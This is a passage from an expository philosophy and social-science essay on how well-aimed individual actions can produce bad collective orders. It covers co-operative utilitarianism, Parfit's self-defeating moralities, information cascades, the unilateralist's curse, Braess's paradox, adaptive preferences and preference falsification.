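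A theory could get around the proof by saying that if the other agent does not push, one should refrain from pushing while thinking of a larger number than any the other is thinking of. Whiff and Poof cannot both do this, so they can no longer both satisfy the theory when neither pushes. Regan sets such theories aside as gimmicks, but they show that the way to escape the proof is to require something of agents besides the act itself.

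### Can a theory restore harmony?

Regan's proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, requires agents to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating. An agent must first be willing to join others in producing the best consequences. He must then correctly identify the other people who are willing and well informed, and find out how everyone else will behave or would respond. Finally, he works out the best plan for the willing group given that behaviour, and does his part.

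If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff has nobody to co-operate with and should not push either, as act utilitarianism also implies. But if both satisfy the theory, they will recognise each other as willing to co-operate, see that their best joint plan is for both to push, and do so. The same reasoning applies to willing groups of any size, so Regan concludes that the theory is adaptable.

He means co-operation in a demanding sense. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both selfish and both push because they wrongly think it will benefit them. They produce 10, but they have not co-operated. Poof also fails to co-operate if he means well but wrongly thinks Whiff is selfish. To co-operate, each needs some correct beliefs about the other and must have no false beliefs at higher levels, such as about what the other believes about him.

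This makes it hard to say who belongs to the group. Whether Poof is co-operating depends partly on what he has concluded about Whiff, and vice versa. Roy Harrod had similarly suggested that people should consider how many others are moral enough to join in, and Jonathan Harrison dismissed the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan devotes a chapter and an appendix to showing that it is neither. He also admits that his definitions leave out any effects of the decision procedure apart from the acts it leads to. In an emergency, for example, the time people spend finding out who will help could do harm.

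Even if the theory is coherent, it links good results to everyone's doing what they ought only because it requires them to be right about each other. Suppose Poof is ready to do his part but has strong, misleading evidence that Whiff is selfish. Poof does not push, and Whiff, who has found out what Poof believes, does not push either. The result is 6, even though Poof's aim was good and his belief was reasonable. Poof has failed to satisfy co-operative utilitarianism because he misidentified Whiff.

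Douglas Portmore also looks beyond acts, but starts from a general account of an agent's options. According to his maximalism, an act is permissible only if it belongs to some permissible course of action that is as fully specified as the agent's options can be. He adds that people's options include the attitudes they can form by responding to reasons, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Whiff's options therefore include more than pushing and not pushing. If he could have responded to the reasons for a co-operative attitude and did not, he can fall short even though not pushing was the best act available given Poof's choice. Portmore's view also avoids the theorem by giving up exclusive act-orientation. It has a similar drawback, since well-meaning agents may fail to form the attitudes that would have led them to co-operate.

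Alexander Dietz argues that people can have collective reasons, which apply to them together and not to each of them separately. Whiff and Poof together have a reason to push both buttons, and when neither pushes, they fail to act on it. But Dietz thinks that such a reason gives each person a reason to do their part only if the others will do theirs, so it gives Whiff no reason to push when Poof will not. His account therefore lets us criticise the pair without criticising either member, which fits the structural view well.

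Others see no need for a repair. In *Cooperation, 'Ought Morally', and Principles of Moral Harmony*, Kierland (2006) defends the theory that people ought morally to do the best they can, on a suitable understanding of "best". He argues that views that add a requirement of co-operativeness are problematic, and that cases like Whiff and Poof give no reason to abandon the original theory. His position has some merit, because act utilitarianism is an account of what each agent should do, and it is right about each agent in the bad equilibrium, where Whiff would make things worse by pushing. But this defence requires giving up the Principle of Moral Harmony, and with it the idea that a bad order is always evidence of wrongdoing.

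Baum tries to keep more of the principle. He begins with Germany in 2022, when the country risked running short of Russian gas and its economics minister told citizens that every kilowatt hour they saved would help. Critics replied that one household's savings were a drop in the ocean. Baum thinks disputes like this one depend on whether moral harmony holds. His revised theory draws on game theory, and he considers several ways to evaluate an act whose results depend on other people, including calculating its expected value, ruling out dominated options and allowing agents to choose at random. He thinks a consequentialist can accept the remaining disharmony as reasonable.

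Regan's game with totals of 3, 4 and 0 gives an independent reason to expect some disharmony. The best total, 4, results if only Whiff pushes or only Poof does. Both pushing gives 3, and neither pushing gives 0. If the two cannot communicate and nothing distinguishes them, neither can work out which part to play, even with good motives and full knowledge of the table. J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such games each agent should choose at random, with the probabilities that would be best if both used them. Here each should push with a probability of 80%, which gives an expected total of 3.2. That is more than the 3 from both pushing, but less than 4.

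### When morality gives people different aims

Whiff and Poof want the same thing, so the best pattern is always open to them if they can find it. Most people have moral aims that differ from one another's, because they think they owe more to their own children, friends, patients or fellow citizens than to strangers. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this common-sense morality can direct people to a result that is worse by the standard of each person's own duties, rather than just leave them without guidance.

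In his most extreme example, two strangers who cannot communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. The table shows how many children survive in each family, parent A's first, assuming the parents do not rescue the same child.

| | B saves one of B's own | B saves three of A's |
|---|---|---|
| A saves one of A's own | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
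| A saves three of B's | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, one more of A's children survives if A saves one of A's own, and the same is true for B. But if both favour their own children, two children live, whereas six would have lived, three in each family, if neither had done so. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like that of the two devoted parents described earlier.

The dilemma also arises in less dreadful cases, whenever each parent can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. It requires only that parents give their own children some priority. Common-sense morality includes such a priority but does not make it absolute, since a parent may not let a stranger die to spare their own child a bruise.

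Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives to each of them will be worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. The word "successfully" excludes cases in which people try to follow the theory and fail. The word "each" means that both families do worse, rather than one losing more than the other gains.

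Consequentialism cannot be self-defeating in this way, because it is agent-neutral, meaning it gives everyone the same aims. If people's acts together achieve those aims as well as possible, everyone must be following the theory successfully. Parfit considers a game like Whiff and Poof and concludes that consequentialism "merely fails to direct us towards these outcomes". Common-sense morality is agent-relative, so it gives A the aim that A's children do well and B the aim that B's children do well. In the table above, it directs both parents away from an outcome that each would prefer.

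Parfit argues that the problem arises because people give priority to particular people, whether themselves or others. If two prisoners let their lawyers decide for them, and each lawyer puts their own client first, both clients get longer sentences. Poor fishermen who catch as much as they can to feed their children may use up the fish that all the children depend on. Governments that put their own citizens first can leave the citizens of every country worse off. Replacing selfishness with devotion to a family, a client or a nation may leave the payoffs unchanged, and in some games more altruism makes the result worse.

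Parfit proposes revising common-sense morality only when it defeats itself, rather than concluding that people should care about everyone equally. Under R1, the first part of his revision, everyone in such cases should ideally do what will better achieve the moral aims of each. The two parents should therefore save each other's children.

A parent could object that it is wrong to neglect one's own children, however badly things turn out. Parfit replies that this assumes what is in question, which is whether putting them first is right in such a case. A more promising defence is that each parent does succeed individually. Someone who believes it is rational to pursue one's own interests can say this about the Prisoner's Dilemma, because theirs is a theory about what is rational for one person. Parfit thinks morality must succeed collectively, because on most accounts it concerns how everyone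 should act. Kantians, for instance, hold that people should act only in ways they could rationally will everyone to act, and no parent could rationally will a practice that is worse for all the children, including their own.

For those who reject such accounts, he adds that common-sense morality itself comes close to supporting the revision. If the parents could talk, each would have a duty to their own children to make a conditional promise: "I will save yours if you promise to save mine." They would then be promising to follow R1. This shows that they have reason to want an agreement, but it is weaker support for acting as if they had one. A promise helps A's children because it changes what B does, so if A saves B's children without any promise, A's children gain nothing. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that morality must succeed collectively, and a parent who denies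 that claim can reject R1 without contradiction.

R1 would not always change what happens, either. Parfit thinks it is better on the whole for parents to love their children, and that parents who do may find it impossible to let one of their own die to save three of a stranger's. So in the case of the eight children, two parents with the motives they ought to have might still save only two children. He sees less excuse for governments, which should be able to stop favouring their own citizens when doing so would be better for all citizens.

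R1 also assumes that everyone will comply. Parfit adds two claims for ordinary situations, in which some people will not. R2 concerns public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped provide them. Under R2, parents ought to contribute to a public good for their children if they believe there will be at least *k* contributors, where *k* is the smallest number at which the contributors' children do better than if nobody had contributed. R3 extends this to other special duties. Under R3, people should give no priority to those they are specially bound to if they believe that at least *k* others will do the same.

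To illustrate the threshold, suppose that there are 100 families, and that each parent's contribution takes 10 units of benefit from that parent's own children and gives 1 unit to the children of every family. If *n* parents contribute, each contributor's children gain *n* − 10 units. With ten contributors this gain is zero, so *k* is 11. If everyone contributes, each family's children gain 90 units. Yet however many others contribute, each parent's contribution leaves that parent's own children 9 units worse off than if the parent had not contributed. Love for one's own children is therefore not enough to make parents contribute, even above the threshold, so R2 has to make contributing a duty.

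With this duty in place, universal contribution is stable among parents who comply with R2 and expect each other to contribute, but universal refusal is stable too. If every parent believes that fewer than 11 will contribute, R2 requires nothing of them. Nobody contributes, so their beliefs turn out to be true, and all the children go without the 90 units. The revision has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem like that of Whiff and Poof, and the result now depends on what the parents expect of one another.

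## The view that limited knowledge decides

Parents who follow Parfit's revised morality can let their children down just by underestimating how many others will contribute. One view is that gaps in knowledge like this explain why well-aimed actions produce bad collective orders. People may not know an action's effects, facts that only others know, or things about the others themselves, such as how far they share one's moral views or what most of them really approve of. If limited knowledge were the whole explanation, well-meaning people would achieve better collective results as they learned more and told each other more.

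### Failures of foresight

Merton's 1936 essay on unanticipated consequences lists several reasons people fail to foresee the results of their actions. The most obvious is ignorance. In the 1840s, doctors in Vienna went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies without disinfecting their hands, because nobody yet knew that they were carrying infections to the mothers.

Another source is error, and Merton thought that habit was an especially common cause of it. People assume that whatever has worked before will work again. A fishing village may have always made up for a poor season by staying out longer. If the catch is now poor because the stock is running out, doing so again will make matters worse.

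People may also want an immediate result so badly that they do not consider later ones. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". A household that needs fuel for the winter may cut down the trees on the slope above its house without thinking about landslides.

Basic values can have a similar effect, since someone who believes that duty requires an action may not consider its consequences. Merton's example is Max Weber's account of Protestant asceticism, in which believers worked hard and spent little because they thought God required it. This made them rich, and their wealth weakened the asceticism that had produced it.

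Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Karl Marx forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and that workers would grow poorer. Merton thought that socialist preaching based on this forecast had encouraged workers to organise and so slowed the process Marx described.

Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, describes Merton's list as a list of cognitive factors and counts complexity as a separate item. Mica finds that some later sociologists accepted the list and others extended or replaced it, often without considering one another's revisions.

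Some items on the list, however, are not shortages of information. The household on the slope may know that tree roots hold soil in place, and the devout worker may regard the consequences as irrelevant. In both cases, the problem is that people do not use what they know or could easily find out. Self-defeating predictions raise a different problem, because the information itself changes the facts. If a radio station announces that the coast road will be empty at noon, so many drivers may take it that the prediction turns out false.

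### Knowledge that nobody has in full

Merton's examples mostly concern what a particular person or organisation fails to foresee. The economist Friedrich Hayek drew attention to knowledge that people do have, but that never comes together in one place. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argues that finding the best use of the available means would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the relevant facts about those means and people's preferences, but no one does. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are free this week. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics cannot convey it to a central authority, because compiling them means ignoring the small differences of place and quality on which a good decision may depend.

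Hayek concluded that decisions should lie with "the man on the spot". But he too needs some information from elsewhere to fit his plans to other people's, and Hayek thought that prices provide it. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for it. Its price goes up, and people who use tin begin to use less. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the prices of those, and the adjustment spreads. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin has become scarce, or even that it has.

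Ignorance of the whole does not by itself explain a bad order. Everybody in Hayek's tin market is ignorant of nearly everything that affects it, yet they still move in the right direction. The result depends on whether each person receives the information that bears on their own decision. A manufacturer can learn from the price of tin how badly other buyers want it, but the price leaves out external effects such as smoke from the smelter.

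Hayek also claimed that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". This fits his example of tin better than the late sowing in Palanpur, which would remain a problem even if nothing ever changed.

### Teams with different information

Hayek's buyers and sellers have different aims as well as different knowledge, so his examples do not isolate the effect of knowledge. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner isolated it by studying groups whose members all want the same thing. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) describes a team in their sense as a group whose members share one objective but have different information, whether or not they can communicate. Each member follows a rule that specifies what to do for each thing they might observe.

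A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set would give the team a better expected result. It is person-by-person optimal if no member could improve the team's expected result by changing only their own rule. Yüksel and Saldi (2016) make explicit in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* that person-by-person optimality is the same as Nash equilibrium. Team-optimal rules are always person-by-person optimal, for the reason given earlier about agents who maximise the same function, but a person-by-person optimal set can still give the team a worse expected result than some other set would.

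Suppose a surgeon and an anaesthetist live in different towns and cannot contact each other. Each can travel to a village clinic where a patient needs an operation. The operation does 10 units of good, but only if both come. Each doctor is equally likely to have a quiet or a busy day, independently of the other, and knows only about their own. If a doctor leaves town, the patients there lose 1 unit of good on a quiet day and 8 units on a busy one. Both doctors care only about the total good of all the patients.

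| Rule that both doctors follow | Expected total good |
|---|---|
| Never travel | 0 |
| Travel only on quiet days | 1.5 |
| Always travel | 1 |

If they travel only on quiet days, both turn up one time in four, for an average gain of 2.5 units. Each has a quiet day half the time, and the patients at home lose 1 unit when they travel on it, so the average loss across both towns is 1 unit and the net gain is 1.5. If they always travel, the operation always takes place, but the patients in the two towns lose 9 units on average.

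All three rules are person-by-person optimal. If the surgeon never travels, the anaesthetist's journey achieves nothing, so the anaesthetist should stay at home. If the surgeon always travels, the anaesthetist's journey makes the operation possible, which is worth 10 units, enough to justify going even on a busy day. If the surgeon travels only on quiet days, the journey has an even chance of leading to an operation, so it is worth 5 units on average. That is more than is lost by travelling on a quiet day and less than is lost on a busy one, so the anaesthetist should also travel only on quiet days. Two doctors with the same unselfish aim can therefore settle on a rule that yields 0 or 1 when another would yield 1.5.

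Now suppose the doctors get telephones and can tell each other whether they are busy that day. The best plan is to operate unless both are busy, because the operation is worth 10 units and they give up only 9 for it if just one of them is busy. This plan yields 2.5 units on average, 1 more than their best rule without telephones, so they were losing that unit by not knowing about each other's day. That lack of knowledge does not explain why they might get 0 instead of 1.5. If they have never travelled and expect this to continue, neither has a reason to set out on hearing that the other has a quiet day. The telephones would help with that only if the doctors also used them to make a plan and trusted each other to carry it out.

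In some teams this gap cannot arise. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, describe a result that Radner published in 1962 about static teams, in which no member's information depends on what another member does. For a class of static teams whose cost is strictly convex and varies smoothly with the members' actions, the best joint rules are also the only ones that are person-by-person optimal. Such a cost is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, so if no member can move downhill alone, the team is already at the bottom.

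The doctors fall outside this result because they can only go or stay. The result can also fail when choices are gradual, if the payoff has a sharp edge. Suppose two people each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and the team's payoff is three times the smaller effort, minus the sum of both efforts. If both choose 0, the payoff is 0, and either person would lower it by trying harder alone. If both choose 1, the payoff is 1. Every pair of equal efforts is person-by-person optimal, but the best pair is the one where both choose 1. Many joint tasks are like this because the weakest contribution limits how well they go.

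Finding good decision rules is also harder when one member's action affects what another observes, because the action may then be useful for the information it conveys as well as for its direct effect. Hans Witsenhausen devised a problem of this type that looks simple, with two decisions, linear relations, normally distributed uncertainty and quadratic costs. He proved that a best pair of rules exists and that it is not linear. Gupta and colleagues noted in 2015 that the explicit form of this pair was still unknown.

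### Information cascades

The doctors have to act without learning anything about each other. When people act in turn, the later ones can learn from what the earlier ones did, but in two models published in 1992 their choices may stop improving almost at once. One model is by Abhijit Banerjee, and the other is by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. An information cascade occurs when someone who has seen what others did does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

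Suppose one of two medical treatments, A and B, is better, and each is equally likely to be that one. Doctors choose between them in turn, and each wants only to choose the better treatment. Each has a private piece of evidence, or signal, which points to the better treatment two times in three. The signals are independent. Each doctor sees which treatments the earlier doctors chose, but not their signals or how their patients fared. A doctor who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

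The first doctor follows her own signal, so the second can infer what it was. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own. Either way, others can infer his signal from his choice. Now suppose both chose A and the third doctor's signal points to B. She has two signals for A and one for B, so A is the better treatment with a probability of two in three, and she should choose it. She would also have chosen A if her signal had pointed to A, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was, as is everybody after him, and once one treatment leads by two, all later doctors choose it.

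It can lock in on the wrong treatment. Before a cascade begins, the doctors can be taken in pairs:

- With probability 4/9, both signals are right and a correct cascade begins.
- With probability 1/9, both are wrong and a wrong cascade begins.
- With probability 4/9, the signals conflict, so they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh.

The first pair to agree is therefore wrong with probability 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five. After ten doctors, the chance that a cascade has begun is about 98%.

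None of these doctors has made a mistake. A doctor who relied only on their own signal would be wrong one time in three, so imitating earlier doctors improves their chances and is what they should do for their patients. But those who come later lose information, because imitators' choices don't reveal their own signals. If 101 doctors could see all their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

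Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review three decades of work on the theory. In their version, a person who finds the evidence balanced tosses a coin. This makes the second choice a less reliable guide to the second signal, and with signals that are right two times in three, a cascade is wrong two times in seven. They also stress that cascades are fragile. Even if a thousand doctors have chosen A, their choices reflect a lead of at most two signals. If a new trial as reliable as one private signal points to B, the lead falls to at most one, and the next doctor whose own signal favours B chooses B. They suggest that this may be why surgical fads and quack treatments can spread widely and then collapse. They also cite evidence that patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

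Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in the laboratory in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, and the other with two dark balls and one light ball. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and each subject privately saw one ball drawn from it and put back. The subjects guessed the urn aloud in turn and earned money for a correct guess. In this version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible.

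Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and varied the incentives. They observed substantial cascades when subjects had a reason to conform to one another's reports. They also tried a majority rule, which gave early guessers a reason to reveal their own signals because a correct majority benefited everyone.

Others have doubted that people in these experiments reason as the model assumes. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, point out that Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler got results that conflicted with Anderson and Holt's on crucial issues, and they ran an expanded repetition with 227 subjects to investigate. The design is one reason for doubt, because when the two urns mirror each other, a subject who counts the guesses and joins the majority will behave much like one who works out the probabilities. In longer sequences,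 people also break cascades more often than the theory predicts by following a contrary signal, which gives later subjects new information. Real cascades may therefore be less rigid than those in the model, partly because people trust their own evidence more than they should.

### The unilateralist's curse

Trusting one's own judgement has dangers too. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups of well-meaning people who disagree about whether an action would do good, when any one of them could take it alone. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one believes it would help people prepare defences and mentions it at a conference, and the details are soon widely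 known.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose the true value of an action is −1, so that nobody should take it. Each judge estimates the value with an independent error that is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. A single judge acts wrongly only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. With *n* judges, the chance that at least one acts is

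1 − (0.84)ⁿ.

The chance that the action happens is about 16% with one judge, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The judges are unbiased, since their errors average zero. But one favourable estimate is enough for the action to happen, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judge.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position defer to the group to some extent. The judges could talk and pool their evidence. If five judges act on the average of their estimates, the chance of a wrong action falls from 58% to about 1%. They could also vote, which is easier because nobody has to explain their reasons. Five judges who follow the majority will act wrongly about 3% of the time.

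If the judges cannot communicate, each can still reason that their decision to act makes a difference only if all the others have judged the action harmful and decided not to act. That is evidence that the judge has overestimated the action's value, so each should require more than a slightly positive estimate before acting. If each of five judges acts only when their estimate is above about 0.83, the group's chance of acting wrongly returns to 16%, the same as a single judge's.

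Deferring to the group can prevent an action that would do good. If the action's true value is +1, a single judge misses the opportunity 16% of the time. Five judges who are each free to act alone will almost never miss it, while five who follow the majority will miss it about 3% of the time. Societies have often depended on a lone scientist or whistle-blower who was right when colleagues were wrong, and many people already find it hard to go against a group. The case for conformity is strongest when the action cannot be undone, because a group that wrongly holds back can usually change its mind later.

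The problem reverses if every member can veto an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Five members with vetoes will block an action worth +1 as often as five members who can each act alone would take one worth −1, so the remedy under a veto is for each member to be slower to object.

The calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty report, they will tend to err together, and neither voting nor averaging will help much. Deference can have the same effect. If the judges announce their views in turn and each gives way to the earlier ones, they may start a cascade, in which their apparent agreement rests on the opinions of the first two. They would do better to write down their own estimates before hearing anyone else's. Advice to rely more or less on others is therefore of little use unless we know how the group shares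 its information.

### When more communication makes inquirers less reliable

In both cascades and the unilateralist's curse, people would do far better if they could see all of one another's evidence, which seems to support the view that limited knowledge decides. But sharing evidence can also lead people to collect less of it afterwards.

Kevin Zollman studied this possibility in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose repeatedly between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each uses the method they think is better, then updates their opinion of the new one based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Zollman simulated communities with different patterns of connection. Communities in which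 everyone saw everyone else's results settled on the better method less often than communities connected in a ring, where scientists heard only from their two neighbours. The well-connected communities were faster, however.

In a simplified case, suppose the old treatment cures half of all patients and the new one cures 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Three doctors each try the new treatment on five patients and will abandon it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is a 21% chance that fewer than half of the 15 patients recover. All three doctors then abandon the better treatment, and they get no further results to correct the mistake. If they don't pool, each doctor is more likely to be misled, with a 32% chance, but the chance that all three are misled is only about 3%. Usually at least one continues with the new treatment, and the others can learn from that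 doctor later.

Zollman returned to the topic in 2010 with the history of research on stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a large study failed to find any in the stomach, and most of the field adopted the theory that excess acid was the cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial theory in the 1980s, and it proved right for most ulcers. Zollman suggests that the field might have done better if the negative study had been less widely known, or if more researchers had been stubborn enough to continue. In his simulations, either limited communication or strong initial opinions preserved a useful diversity of research for long enough. The two together could preserve it for too long, so that the community failed to agree on the better theory.

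Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that less communication helps mainly when the problem is hard because the community is small, the samples are small or the two methods are nearly equally good. With more scientists or more data, a misleading run of results is less likely to put everyone off the better method, and the well-connected community is about as reliable as the ring and quicker. A community can also share everything and still correct its mistakes if some of its scientists keep testing the less popular method whatever they believe.

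Zollman's models are therefore weak support for restricting communication in general, though they are evidence against the idea that a community of inquirers always becomes more reliable when its members share more information. His scientists lack a reason to test a method that currently looks worse, even though the results would be useful to everyone. A team that planned its research together could share all its results and still assign somebody to the unpopular method.

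### When information harms the people who receive it

Misleading evidence causes the trouble in Zollman's models, but true and complete information can also make an order worse. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer. *On Information Controls* (2026) presents this as a result about information by supposing that the road already existed and drivers have just learned of it.

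Drivers travel from A to D through either B or C. The roads from A to B and from C to D are narrow, and the time each takes equals the fraction of all drivers who use it. The roads from B to D and from A to C are wide and always take 1 unit of time. While drivers know only these two routes, half take each one, and every journey takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 units.

A short link also runs from B to C and takes no time. Once everyone knows about it, taking the narrow road from A to B and then the link is never slower than taking the wide road from A to C, and it is faster unless every driver uses the narrow road. Similarly, taking the link and then the second narrow road from B to D is never slower than taking the wide road, and it is faster unless every driver uses that narrow road. In equilibrium, all the drivers therefore go from A to B to C to D. Both narrow roads are full, and every journey takes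 2 units. No driver can save time by switching back alone, since either of the old routes would also take 2.

In simulations by Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), reported in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, the paradox could still occur both when drivers chose their routes from their own past experience and when they used information like that of a modern navigation app.

Usually only some drivers know about a short cut. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, study networks in which different drivers know about different roads, and ask whether drivers who learn about more roads can end up with longer journeys as a result. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the drivers in the example above know about the link. They all use it, while the rest divide equally between the two old routes. Each narrow road then carries (1 + *f*)/2 of the traffic,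 so the journey times are:

- 1 + *f* for drivers who know about the link;
- 1.5 + *f*/2 for drivers who do not.

If only a fifth of the drivers know of the link, their journeys take 1.2 units, less than the original 1.5, but everyone else's now take 1.6. If more than half know, even their own journeys take longer than when nobody knew. When a fraction *f* of drivers know, the average journey time is 1.5 + *f*²/2, so it rises with every additional driver who learns of the link. Yet as long as anyone is uninformed, informed drivers have shorter journeys than the rest, so each driver has good reason to want the information.

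Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that the informational paradox cannot occur in one class of simply structured networks, and that it can occur in any network outside this class for some travel times. This class is narrower than the one in which Braess's original paradox is impossible, so drivers can suffer from learning about a road even in some networks where building one would never hurt. However, the worst equilibrium among drivers with unequal knowledge is no less efficient than the worst ordinary equilibrium.

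Someone deciding alone cannot expect to lose by receiving free and accurate information, because they can always ignore it and act as before. The same is true of a team that adopts its best joint rule, which is why telephones could only raise the best result open to the two doctors. If the drivers all ignored the link, their journeys would again take 1.5 units, but each of them would gain by using it while the others stayed away. As the structural view holds, the loss comes from how their journey times depend on one another. The drivers had avoided it before because they did not know about the link.

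*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a variant in which drivers are unsure at first whether a new highway is open, and all of them do worse when they can find out. The same paradox arises when computers route data through a network, and the paper suggests that engineers could avoid it by changing the signals routers receive about the state of the network, without redesigning how they choose routes. With human drivers, this remedy would mean withholding from each driver a fact that would shorten their own journey, and it would work only while few of them found out.

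## The view that the preferences are distorted

On a fourth view, the fault can lie in what people want or say they want, unlike in Braess's example, where the drivers reasonably want a shorter journey. People may have stopped wanting what they cannot get, claim to want things they do not, or want others to lose. In each case, they can choose well by their own standards and still do badly.

### Adaptive preferences

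In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster made this the starting point of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). Aesop's fox has a false belief about the grapes, but a fox could also judge them correctly and stop wanting them. That fox would have an adaptive preference, which comes from adjusting one's wants to what is available.

Elster raised the case as a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by how fully people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if somebody fences off the vine. But he stopped wanting the grapes only because he could not have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for the fence.

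Elster argues that wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and that people's wants can shift to relieve the discomfort without their intending or noticing it. He distinguishes this from character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their wants, as when a Stoic trains herself to care less about wealth. Suppose two men cannot afford to travel. One takes up birdwatching so that he will enjoy staying near home. The other finds himself thinking that foreign cities are dirty and overrated. Elster thought that planners usually come to value more highly what they can have, whereas people who adapt tend to think less of what they cannot have. People who adapt can also give up more than their circumstances require.

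The birdwatcher can explain his new preference and still endorse it, but the other man probably could not. If he realised that he disparaged foreign cities only because he could not afford them, he would have reason to doubt his opinion.

One sign of adaptation is that the want returns when the option does. Elster used this to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose a man prefers country life while he lives in the country, then moves to a city and comes to prefer city life. If he has learned from experience of both, he should still prefer the city after moving back. If he prefers the country again, his preference has probably just adapted to where he lives. The test is not decisive, since a want may fail to return because the person is now too old or out of practice to enjoy the option. It also can't be used until somebody restores the option.

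Elster suggested a further condition. If people know they are free to do something and free not to do it, their preference does not come from having no alternative, though it may still come from other influences, such as advertising.

Amartya Sen brought the problem into development economics. He argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want only what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a bad guide to how they are doing. One of his examples is a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were an especially deprived group, but only 2.5% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

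Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand better services. Their wants may have returned once change seemed possible. But they may have wanted water all along and seen no point in complaining, or the programme may have taught them what the government could provide.

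Nussbaum thinks some adaptation is harmless. Children who would like to fly like birds give up the wish, and nobody regards this as an injustice. She relies on a list of central capabilities to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. These are things people should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and moving about freely.

An order can be efficient by preferences that have adapted to it and still be bad. Suppose that every family in a village has one daughter, and that an evening class for girls would cost each family 2 units of good. The girls have stopped wanting a class because there has never been one. By their present preferences, opening it would leave every family 2 units worse off. But if the class were running, the girls would come to value it at 10 units, and closing it would then leave every family 8 units worse off. Each arrangement is therefore Pareto-better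 than the other by the preferences people have under it. The first welfare theorem takes preferences as given, so it does not help to choose between the two arrangements.

Girls who have the class and know that they may attend or stay away meet Elster's condition, while girls who have never had a class do not. This gives some reason to trust the preferences of girls who have the choice, even though those who like the class may merely have adapted to having it.

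Tanya and Cinque would both welcome a binding agreement to cooperate, but the villagers' families would vote unanimously against the class. Better coordination would not help them, and if they learned more about one another's present wants, they would only find that everyone agrees.

### Preference falsification

People can also appear to agree when they do not. In *The Power of the Powerless*, Havel (1978) describes a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. Headquarters sent him the sign with his vegetables. He does not care about its message, and displays it because refusing could bring trouble. A woman who stopped at the window could say whether he had tomatoes, but would probably not have noticed the slogan. He would be ashamed to display a sign that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", even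 though it would be closer to the truth.

No single sign matters much, but the signs are in shop windows and on lampposts everywhere, and together they remind people what everyone else does and what they must do to be left in peace. Havel then imagines that the greengrocer stops displaying them. His superiors send him to work in the warehouse and cut his pay, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. Most of the people who punish him do so without conviction, under the same pressure he once felt. His compliance was well-aimed, because it protected him and his family, but it also added to the pressure on everybody else to comply.

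The economist Basu (2022), in *Moral Responsibility and The Republic of Beliefs*, discusses the greengrocer alongside David Hume's claim that even the most despotic government rests on opinion. Police and judges also base their choices on what they expect others to do, so a ruler's orders have force only if enough people expect others to carry them out.

The economist Timur Kuran calls the greengrocer's behaviour preference falsification, which occurs when social pressure leads someone to publicly express a preference they do not hold. Unlike someone with an adaptive preference, the greengrocer still knows what he wants. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot.

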